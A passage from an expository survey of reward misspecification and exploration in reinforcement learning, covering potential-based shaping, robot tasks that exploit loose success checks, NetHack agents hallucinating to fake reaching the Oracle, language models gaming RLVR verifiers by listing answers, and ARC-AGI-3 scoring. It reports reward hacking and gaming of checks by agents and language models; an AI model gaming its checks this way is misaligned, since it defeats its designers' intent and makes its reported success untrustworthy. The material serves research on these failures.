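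Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Every move loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, for a net gain of 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. The lamp in the parcel corridor had the same flaw.

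### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without this risk. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that moves to a lower potential has to give points back. In Klassen's example, where $\gamma = 1$, a move away from the goal now costs an extra 3 points. A round trip earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2 points, exactly what it cost before anyone added a bonus.

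The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, its bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For episodes that do end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in every final state. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

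Individual steps around a loop can still earn points, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If every state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each step earns −9 + 10 = 1 point. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 10 points whatever the agent does, so looping gives it no advantage.

In the parcel corridor, the designers could turn the lamp into a potential of 3 in cell 8 and 0 elsewhere. The agent would gain 3 points when it enters cell 8 and lose 3 when it leaves. Shuttling between cells 8 and 9, which used to score 191, would now score −100. The agent would lose 103 points for its steps to the right and keep 3 from the lamp only because time runs out while it is in cell 8. Final states need a potential of zero to remove this leftover. Delivering the parcel would score 92, again the highest possible score.

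Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment. Designers can rule this out only if they know more about their particular environment.

This weakens the case for simple rewards, because designers can give frequent hints without misspecifying the reward. But the guarantee covers only which policy is best, and an agent may still fail to find that policy. If the potential is the straight-line distance to the coffee machine, the robot can still get stuck in the dead end. An agent that compares only the total scores of whole episodes gets no help, because the potential changes every total by the same amount. Potentials help algorithms that learn from individual steps, and Ng and colleagues report that good potentials substantially cut learning time. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best total reward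 obtainable from each state, which designers would know only if they had already solved the task.

The theorem also takes the original reward for granted. If that reward is misspecified, the shaped version is misspecified in the same way.

### Four shelves, two of them behind doors

Ecoffet and colleagues tested a simple reward on a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. The arm earns a reward only when the object is on the chosen shelf. Roboticists often restrict an arm's movements to make grasping more likely, but here the program controlled all nine joints over their full range.

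Ordinary PPO, run five times for each shelf, found no reward in a billion frames. At 12.5 actions a second, that is about two and a half years of movement. The Go-Explore search found a successful route for every shelf in all 200 runs, each lasting 20 million frames, or about 18 days of movement. It restored saved simulator states and explored with up to 30 random actions at a time.

In a second comparison, PPO received a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for entering the same cells that Go-Explore used. It also found no reward in ten runs per shelf, each lasting 2 billion frames. The researchers examined 20 of these runs and found that the agent had discovered how to close the gripper around the object in all of them. But in 18, the count for grasping was at least ten times lower than the count for merely touching. A tenth of the visits means about three times the bonus, so the agent had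 a strong incentive to grasp and still couldn't do it reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment by exploratory actions.

Robustification then trained neural networks on ten different routes from each search. A training run counted as successful once the arm kept its success rate above 98.5% for about 20 million frames. Of the 200 runs, 198 succeeded, which is the reported 99%. The other two had not succeeded after 3 billion frames.

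The experiment supports the claim that a good explorer can manage with a sparse reward, but it doesn't show that the designers could leave out detailed knowledge of the task, because they put that knowledge into the cells. Each cell in effect listed the steps in the task, by recording the position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where there was a door, how far the door and its latch had moved.

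Using the list to define cells is still safer than using it to define rewards. If the designers had rewarded the arm each time it touched the latch, it might have learned to tap the latch repeatedly. A cell for a moved latch only gives the search another starting point, and tapping the latch again brings no reward. Like potential-based reward shaping, the cells guide the agent without changing which behavior is best.

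### Objects thrown onto the shelf

The successful routes varied widely. In some, the arm set the object down gently, and in others it threw the object onto the shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues welcomed this variety because it let robustification learn from a wider range of examples.

They also made two changes to keep the object on the shelf. The arm lost 1 point if it took the object off, and during robustification each attempt continued for a while after the object arrived. If placing the object earns 1 point, then without the penalty an object that bounced straight off would still earn that point. With the penalty, and ignoring discounting, the rewards add up to 1 if the object is on the shelf at the end and 0 if it isn't. This has the same form as a potential that is 1 on the shelf and 0 elsewhere.

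The number of extra steps was $\lfloor e^{4X} \rfloor$, where $X$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives between 1 and 54 steps, or up to 4.3 seconds. About half the attempts had seven extra steps or fewer, which is roughly half a second, and a little over a third had more than a second. Because the length of an attempt was unpredictable, the arm had to place the object securely every time.

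These additions covered only whether the object stayed. A throw that lands and stays still earns the full reward, although a person who wanted a cup put away wouldn't want it thrown. The reward also doesn't depend on how hard the arm hits the door or the shelf. Go-Explore may favor rough handling, since it keeps the shorter of two routes with equal rewards and a throw can save time.

The experiment shows that a reward for finishing a task can be incomplete even when the task takes one sentence to describe. Such gaps matter more with a stronger explorer, because it finds more ways to satisfy the reward. The experiment doesn't document a failure, though, since throwing the object was harmless in the simulator and Ecoffet and colleagues do not report how many of the trained arms threw it.

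### A pot shoved toward a can

In August 2026, *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues) reported a similar gap in an experiment that trained two-armed robots in a simulator called RoboTwin 2.0. One task was to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the program that judged success checked only where the can and the pot ended up. Some robots learned to leave the can where it was and push the pot toward it.

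The standard method in this study, GRPO, makes eight attempts at the same scene and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. With a pass-or-fail reward, it learns nothing when all eight get the same result. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups. A method called RL-ZVP keeps learning from such groups by using the policy's own uncertainty. Deng and colleagues instead added a measure of quality to the reward:

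$$R = \text{success} + 0.2\,q,$$

where success is 0 or 1, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the robot hits other objects less hard. A failure earns at most 0.2 and a success at least 1, so gentle handling can never outweigh finishing the task.

They classified a success as a shove if the pot had moved at least 10 centimeters. The simulation figures show the range over five training runs. They also tested each method in 25 trials on a real robot.

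| Method | Shoves, simulation | Shoves, real robot | Clean placements, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 0.7–7.0% | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6–20.0% | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| GRPO with quality score | 0.6–1.3% | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

RL-ZVP had the highest success rate on this task in simulation, partly because the shoves counted as successes. There were too few clean placements on the real robot to rank the methods, but the difference in shoving appears both there and in simulation.

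The simpler reward was easier to exploit, and adding the quality score helped. This is consistent with Ecoffet and colleagues' warning about detailed rewards, because the quality score measures how the robot does the task and doesn't reward partial progress. The robot could still exploit the new reward, since a gentle enough shove would score well.

A fault in the simulator also made the misspecified reward easier to exploit. The shoving began in scenes where the robot reached for the can with the wrong arm and hit the pot on the way. The simulated pot then slid unrealistically far, while the same blow on the real robot moved the pot much less.

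### Testing the success checks themselves

Many robots learn from checks like this one. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such checks, describes several training methods in which the simulator's success check is the only reward. Song, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in the checks of three robot benchmarks, including RoboTwin 2.0, in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026). A language model read each task's instruction and the code of its check, and predicted situations in which the check would not match the instruction. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original check. A second model judged from images whether the robot had done the task.

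Song and colleagues found 61 errors in 49 of the 142 tasks. In 40 cases the check accepted an unfinished task, and in 21 it rejected a finished one. Only three errors came from accepting a result that didn't last, such as a stack of blocks that was already toppling. They fixed these by requiring success to hold for one second, similar to the extra steps Ecoffet and colleagues had used. Most of the other false successes came from checks that left out part of the instruction, accepted too wide a range of positions, or counted the command to open the gripper as a release.

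They then applied the original and repaired checks to the same recorded attempts by existing robot policies. On RoboTwin 2.0, overall success rates fell by only 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, but the rates on some tasks changed drastically. In a bell-ringing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it. On another benchmark, the original checks had been too strict, and repairing them raised success rates by up to 9.1 points. The ranking of the policies didn't change on any of the three benchmarks.

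These results show that even a pass-or-fail reward is hard to write correctly, and that an agent trained on it could find many gaps. The policies hadn't necessarily learned to exploit the checks, since a robot can stop short of a bell just by being inaccurate.

### Language models that list the answers

Developers also train language models on rewards for final outcomes alone. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model has to find a general rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with this method often listed the direction of each train instead of finding the rule. These lists passed because the check tested only whether the answer gave the right direction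 for the trains in the examples.

Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained this way, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had not. The fault was in the check on the finished answer, as the designers had given no hints for partial progress for the models to exploit. Testing the rule on new trains would expose the shortcut.

In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the check covers only the last pair. All the digits are 1 or 2, so a random answer of the right length passes the check one time in 4 and is fully correct one time in 4,096. Every passing answer earns the same reward, so the reward does not favor answers whose other five pairs are also correct. The proposed remedy is to audit answers against the full solution during training.

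## The Oracle task in NetHack

A test of whether an agent completed a task can also fail because it relies on the wrong evidence. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded agents for reaching a character called the Oracle. Some agents earned the reward by eating a hallucinogen and standing next to a monster until it looked like the Oracle.

In NetHack, released in 1987, the player descends more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet, carries it back out, and then has to get through five final levels. Death is permanent. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a test for reinforcement learning in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They wanted an alternative to games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms never change. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so agents can't rely on a memorized route. Agents trained on a small set of dungeons did well on those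 but poorly on new ones, and the gap was small only with at least 1,000 training dungeons.

Küttler and colleagues argued that Go-Explore wouldn't work in NetHack because each episode generates a new dungeon, so an agent can't return to a place stored from an earlier one. They also doubted that shrinking the screen images would group the game's states sensibly, since each screen combines hundreds of possible symbols.

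### A reward that agents never reached

The Oracle is somewhere between levels 5 and 9. In the original task, the agent earns 1,000 points for reaching it and none along the way. The agent loses 0.001 points for each action that doesn't advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall.

Küttler and colleagues trained agents with four different characters for a billion steps each, with and without the RND curiosity bonus. Only one lucky episode succeeded. The agents reached level 1.1 on average, so most never left the first level. The same algorithm, without the bonus, found the stairs to the next level in 50% to 80% of games when that was the task, but the Oracle task gave no reward for finding them.

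### How Motif turns messages into rewards

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, filled this gap with a language model's general knowledge. NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Their method, Motif, works as follows:

1. Collect about 10 million screens from games played by an earlier agent.
2. Show the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages, 500,000 in all, and have it choose the better one or neither. The prompt suggests that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs are good.
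3. Train a reward model, a small network that gives each message a number, to reproduce these choices.
4. Train an agent with PPO to maximize that reward, alone or together with the task's own reward.

In step 3, the reward model assumes that the language model prefers message 1 to message 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers for the two messages. Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

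Motif then sets every reward below the median to zero and divides the rest by $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first, and endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times as much as a single appearance. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, pursuing armor and weapons they had no action to use.

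An agent trained only on Motif's reward, which is derived from a language model's preferences, achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards did better still. Motif's reward also made the agent less likely to kill its own pet. The score-trained agent did so in 99.4% of games, because killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking the agent's kills. With Motif's reward alone, the figure was 33.4%, though it varied widely between runs.

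On the Oracle task, agents trained with the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time, averaged over ten runs. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. RND failed, as did two newer novelty bonuses and a version of Motif that gave all messages equal value.

### Seeing the Oracle on level 1

The successful agents almost never left the first level, which has no Oracle. They survived for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, then killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees monsters as random creatures from anywhere in the game. The agents then found a monster and stayed beside it without attacking until it looked like the Oracle.

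This worked because the environment checks the map as the character sees it, and hallucination changes that map. According to D'Oro's October 2023 blog post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, the environment decides that an agent has finished when the Oracle's symbol appears in a cell next to the agent.

A reader of the post objected that this should almost never succeed. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so if each is equally likely to appear, a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle takes

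$$n = \frac{\ln 0.7}{\ln(384/385)} \approx 137$$

turns next to a monster, which a beginner's character would rarely survive. One of the paper's two lead authors then looked more closely and found that the agent was pressing Enter. This changes the hallucinated creature without using up a turn, so the monster can't attack. The paper itself had described the agent as hoping to survive the encounter.

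The penalty for actions that don't advance the clock was too small to matter. At one chance in 385 per key press, the agent needs 385 presses on average and loses about 0.4 points, while success earned 50 points in the version that Klissarov and colleagues used.

D'Oro calls this *wireheading*, which means tampering with the sensor that determines one's reward instead of doing what the reward is for. The agent did so using only legal moves.

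### The check, the preferences or the combination

The fault was in the success check, which tested whether the agent saw the Oracle's symbol, although its designers wanted the agent to reach the Oracle. NetHack itself worked as intended, since hallucinations are supposed to mislead the player. This makes the behavior a score exploit. The reward had been misspecified since Küttler and colleagues released it, but their own agents played too badly to expose the problem.

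The language model's preferences probably helped the agent discover hallucination, though they did not favor it. The messages with the highest rewards include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat. An agent that often kills monsters and eats corpses will sooner or later eat a yellow mold. Once doing so had led to a success, the task reward was large enough to make the agent repeat it. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1, so one success was worth 500, while a new message one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1.

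They named the general phenomenon *misalignment by composition*: two rewards that each lead to acceptable behavior on their own lead to unwanted behavior when an agent maximizes their sum. The evidence comes from comparing agents that trained on different rewards:

| Reward | Prompt | Success check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | none | original | learns nothing |
| Motif only | default | original | plays sensibly, never finds the Oracle |
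| Both | default | original | about 30% success, by hallucinating |
| Both | reworded | original | goes down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
| Both | default | doesn't count while hallucinating | succeeds less often |

The first row is weak evidence that the task reward was acceptable on its own. The agent in that row behaved harmlessly only because it never found any reward, as D'Oro more or less concedes by calling it incompetent. A capable agent could earn all 50 points by hallucinating even if Motif's reward were zero. The case therefore fits the simpler pattern of the parcel corridor, in which better search, here supplied by Motif, exposes a flaw that was already in the reward.

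One way to test this is to train an agent with Motif until it plays well, then switch off Motif's reward and continue with the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, the sum of the two rewards would not be essential to that behavior. Klissarov and colleagues don't report this experiment.

The name is still useful, because designers who tested each reward separately would have seen no problem. D'Oro expects similar effects in chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

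### A reworded prompt

The fourth row of the table is harder to explain with the faulty check alone. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", had the model comment on its uncertainty, and told it to pick the message most likely to show improvement toward the goal. Agents trained on the resulting preferences went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, although the check would still have accepted a hallucinated one.

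So the check made the exploit possible, and the preferences influenced which of the two solutions the agent found first. The same change of wording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. D'Oro concludes that engineers can hardly predict whether a system like this will behave as they want. That seems right for this task, though testing a single alternative prompt doesn't show how often rewording would help or which of the changes mattered.

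Agents succeeded at the Oracle task much more consistently with preferences from the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, than with those from the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions. But with the default prompt, most successes were in-game hallucinations, so the larger model may mainly have produced agents that were better at exploiting the success check, not at reaching the Oracle.

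### Depth as a second measure

The researchers noticed the exploit because they were curious how the successful agents played, and watched them. They could not have detected it from the 30% success rate alone, which looked like a breakthrough in exploration because every earlier method had scored about zero on the task.

The number of levels each agent had descended would have given it away, and researchers already record this figure routinely in NetHack. The real Oracle is never above level 5. If 30% of games had reached it and the rest had all ended on level 1, the average depth would have been at least

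$$0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.2.$$

A lower average would prove that some of the successes were false. The paper doesn't give the share of successes that came from hallucination, but it must have been nearly all of them, since the agents almost never left level 1.

Klissarov and colleagues then wrote a stricter version of the task, in which the agent has to stand by the Oracle without hallucinating. Motif solved this version less often than the original, but still much more often than the baselines did. Its reward therefore helps agents explore, though the original check made the benefit look larger than it was.

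The stricter check does not seem to have replaced the original as the standard. The documentation of MOSAIC, a software platform that includes NetHack, lists the Oracle task under its usual name, with no separate version for sober agents. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) presents ONI, a successor to Motif that learns its reward from the agent's own games instead of a dataset collected beforehand. ONI matches Motif on a range of sparse-reward NetHack tasks. To interpret any result on the Oracle task, a reader needs to know which check the researchers used or how deep the agents went.

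The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that limits on what agents can see and do put much of the game's complexity out of reach, and reports better performance after changing those limits. Klissarov and colleagues had already run into one such limit. Their agents could choose to eat but could not select most of the food they were carrying, so the researchers added an action that eats a random item.

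### Language models play NetHack

Recent work mostly has language models play the game directly and measures how far they get. BALROG, a set of games for testing such models, takes the deepest level and the highest experience level an agent has reached and estimates how often human players who got that far went on to win. Hallucinating an Oracle would not raise this figure. The figure could still overrate an agent that rushes downstairs, since people who reach the same depth usually have stronger characters. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains its agents on the game score but uses BALROG's figure as the main measure of progress.

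*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published game on BALROG's leaderboard, played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6% by this measure. The leaderboard agent sees only its last 16 observations and has no tools. Fox and colleagues gave agents a complete log of their play, which the agents could search by writing code. The best first game with GPT-5.6 reached 25.7%. They then let each agent play five games in a row and keep its log. The best of the five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, and the highest single result was 40.8%. But all five games used the same random seed, so the agent may have been remembering parts of a particular dungeon as well as learning to play.

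On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won the whole game, which Kenny believes is the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The agent won on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns, playing a dwarven Valkyrie. It had written its own tools for playing and was allowed to consult the game's source code. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues thought machine learning would not solve NetHack in the foreseeable future, but they defined solving it as winning ten games in a row, without retries, in unseen dungeons and with random characters.

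Search has also returned to NetHack. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe a system from the software-testing company Antithesis that finds a winning route within five minutes for nearly 80% of dungeons. They describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents as narrow, relying on lucky dungeons and easy characters. Their result weakens the old argument that methods like Go-Explore are unsuited to NetHack because each game has a new dungeon. That doesn't stop a search if it can keep working on the same dungeon until it finds a way through. But such a search gets many tries at a dungeon where a player gets one, and even at 80% per dungeon, it would win ten in a row only about one time in nine.

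## ARC-AGI-3 and games with unstated goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A search program can retry the same NetHack dungeon as often as it needs to, but ARC-AGI-3 penalizes retries by counting every action. It also gives no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The best AI models scored under 1% at launch, and one scored 100% in November.

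### Playing without instructions

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, though most games allow only some of these. Nothing happens until the player acts. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. The prompt tells AI models that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but not that their actions are counted.

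In a game called ls20, for example, the player has to carry a symbol across a map, change its shape at a certain spot and bring it to a matching object. Later levels add colors and a limited supply of energy.

Nobody tells an agent in Montezuma's Revenge about the key either, but picking up the key earns points, and the agent can practice until it finds them. In ARC-AGI-3, the only feedback is that a level ends when the player wins it, and the score depends on the first encounter with the game. To score well, an agent has to guess what counts as winning before it has ever won.

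An agent that guesses the wrong goal uses up actions and gets no reward. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore test whether an agent finds the intended goal, but not what it would do if a wrong goal were also rewarded, as in NetHack's Oracle task.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. A typical person would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of those attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

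### How the score counts actions

The score for a completed level, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it from the official scoring program, is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the median among first-time players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can think or run calculations for as long as it likes between moves.

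Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels and an agent completes the first five:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 0.0625 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.26 and the weights to 21, so the agent gets 29.8% for this game. A second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 15/21 or 71.4%, so an agent can't make up for an uncompleted level by being very fast on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

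### Explorers in the 2025 preview

The foundation tried out six games in the summer of 2025, three of them public and three hidden, and held a 30-day competition. It ranked entries by the number of hidden levels they completed, and also calculated an early version of the efficiency score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports the results:

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Efficiency score |
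|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | builds a graph of visited states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | builds a graph of visited states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, trains a small neural network while it plays. This helps most in games played by clicking, because there are 4,096 cells to click on and most clicks do nothing. In one public game, the agent made nearly 350 clicks without result before it learned where clicking had an effect. Like a curiosity bonus, the method favors actions that make something happen, whether or not they bring the agent closer to winning.

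Blind Squirrel drops actions that lead in a loop or change nothing. After each level it completes, it trains a network to recognize which actions led toward the win.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe the third-placed entry, which uses no learning at all:

1. Divide the screen into areas of a single color, and hide the bar that shows how many steps remain. Otherwise the same position would look new after every move.
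2. Store the resulting image as a node in a graph, with a list of actions to try there. Areas that look like buttons come first.
3. Try an untested action and record which node it leads to.
4. If the current node has no untested actions of high priority, take the shortest known path to a node that does.
5. If no such node is within reach, move on to actions of lower priority.

The nodes play the same role as the cells in Go-Explore's archive. The archive keeps one route per cell, but the graph keeps every known move between nodes, so the agent can plan a path from wherever it is. The agent tries each action only once per node, whereas Go-Explore's random actions may repeat. One try is enough because the games are deterministic.

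The graph explorer can't load a saved state, so it has to return to earlier states by playing. The games have a reset command, but according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), it only restarts the current level and counts as an action.

In longer tests, the graph explorer completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games, 16 of them in the hidden games. It had completed only 12 hidden levels in the competition because of a bug in its code. It didn't mark actions that caused a reset as tested, so it sometimes repeated the same one over and over. It also failed on levels with too many possible states to search.

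None of this requires an idea of the goal, since the program can try things until the level ends. The preview was meant to test whether agents could learn the rules and infer the goal, but ranking entries by levels completed allowed a program to place well without inferring the goal. Even random play completed six hidden levels, one more than Fluxonian, when Rudakov and colleagues allowed it 4,000 actions per game. The efficiency score partly corrected for this. Fluxonian averaged about 2,400 actions per completed level and had a higher efficiency score than the third-placed graph explorer, which averaged about 23,000.

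### Making exhaustive search expensive

ARC Prize conceded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the full benchmark, the designers ran up to a million random actions on each game and required that they beat no level after the first. They also built graphs of game states to estimate the chance of winning at random, and accepted a level only if that chance was at most 1 in 10,000. First levels were exempt because they are meant to be easy. In ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

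The scoring further discourages search. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for the level, rather than the 10% a simple ratio would give. The official tests also stop an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. StochasticGoose made its 350 fruitless clicks in a game whose first level takes a person fewer than five actions, so under the current rules the test would have ended before the 25th click.

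An agent can still search outside the game without using any actions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against earlier play, and plan inside it. An agent can try thousands of moves in such a program before making one in the real game. It first has to work out the rules, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to test, so this method is hardly a loophole.

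### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50% on the hidden games the foundation uses to test commercial models. The other three models the foundation listed scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The table shows some later scores, the most recent from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
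| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup. It is presumably the adapted one, since the standard score is lower.)

These scores can't come from exhaustive search. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

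Smaller systems have also improved. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the 2026 competition for open-source programs with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

### What the adapted setup changed

A language model doesn't remember earlier moves by itself. The software around it, called a *harness*, determines what the model receives at each turn. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies, not the hidden reasoning behind its moves.

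The adapted harness uses features that the model's developer provides for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. It doesn't add any information about the games.

This matters a lot when the player has to discover the rules. Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a blue square changes the symbol's shape, but doesn't write this down. With the standard harness, the model may need more actions to rediscover it.

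TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. A run with no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of its advantage probably came from a fuller record of the game. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard run, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

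OpenAI had found in July that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, as *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3% and compares it with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's 38.3% is evidently a public-game score, since it is about three times Sol's earlier public-game score of 13.3%. Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the hidden games, so the two scores aren't comparable.

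The adapted score is reasonable evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because people also remember their own thoughts while they play. The standard score is better for comparing models, and it changes the order by putting Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is a mistake, which TNW admits its launch coverage made when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The foundation now reports both setups and labels them. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts that companies use different settings as long as they clearly report them and the cost.

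Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%.

### Overfitting and faults

Because the games are deterministic, a memorized sequence of actions works as well as it did in the original Atari emulator. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It bases official scores on hidden games, with 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition, rather than adding random delays as the Atari researchers did.

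Developers can build a harness around the benchmark's general style even when the games are hidden. A team at Duke University wrote one after seeing three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. The *ARC-AGI-3* report attributes such results to the harness designers' work, and the official leaderboard excludes harnesses built for the benchmark.

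A model could also have trained on many similar games. On the earlier, non-interactive ARC tests, Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colors although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, which is some evidence of such training. ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and hidden games, and can remove results or ban a developer for manipulation. The comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's technical report describes the hidden games as harder, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than those it uses for commercial models.

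The foundation has documented one design fault, in a level where an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. At the time, players were scored against the second-best human on each level, so an unlucky choice could greatly lower a player's score. The foundation switched to the median human and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The foundation has also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions, but its list of changes doesn't include reasons, so the replacements aren't necessarily repairs.

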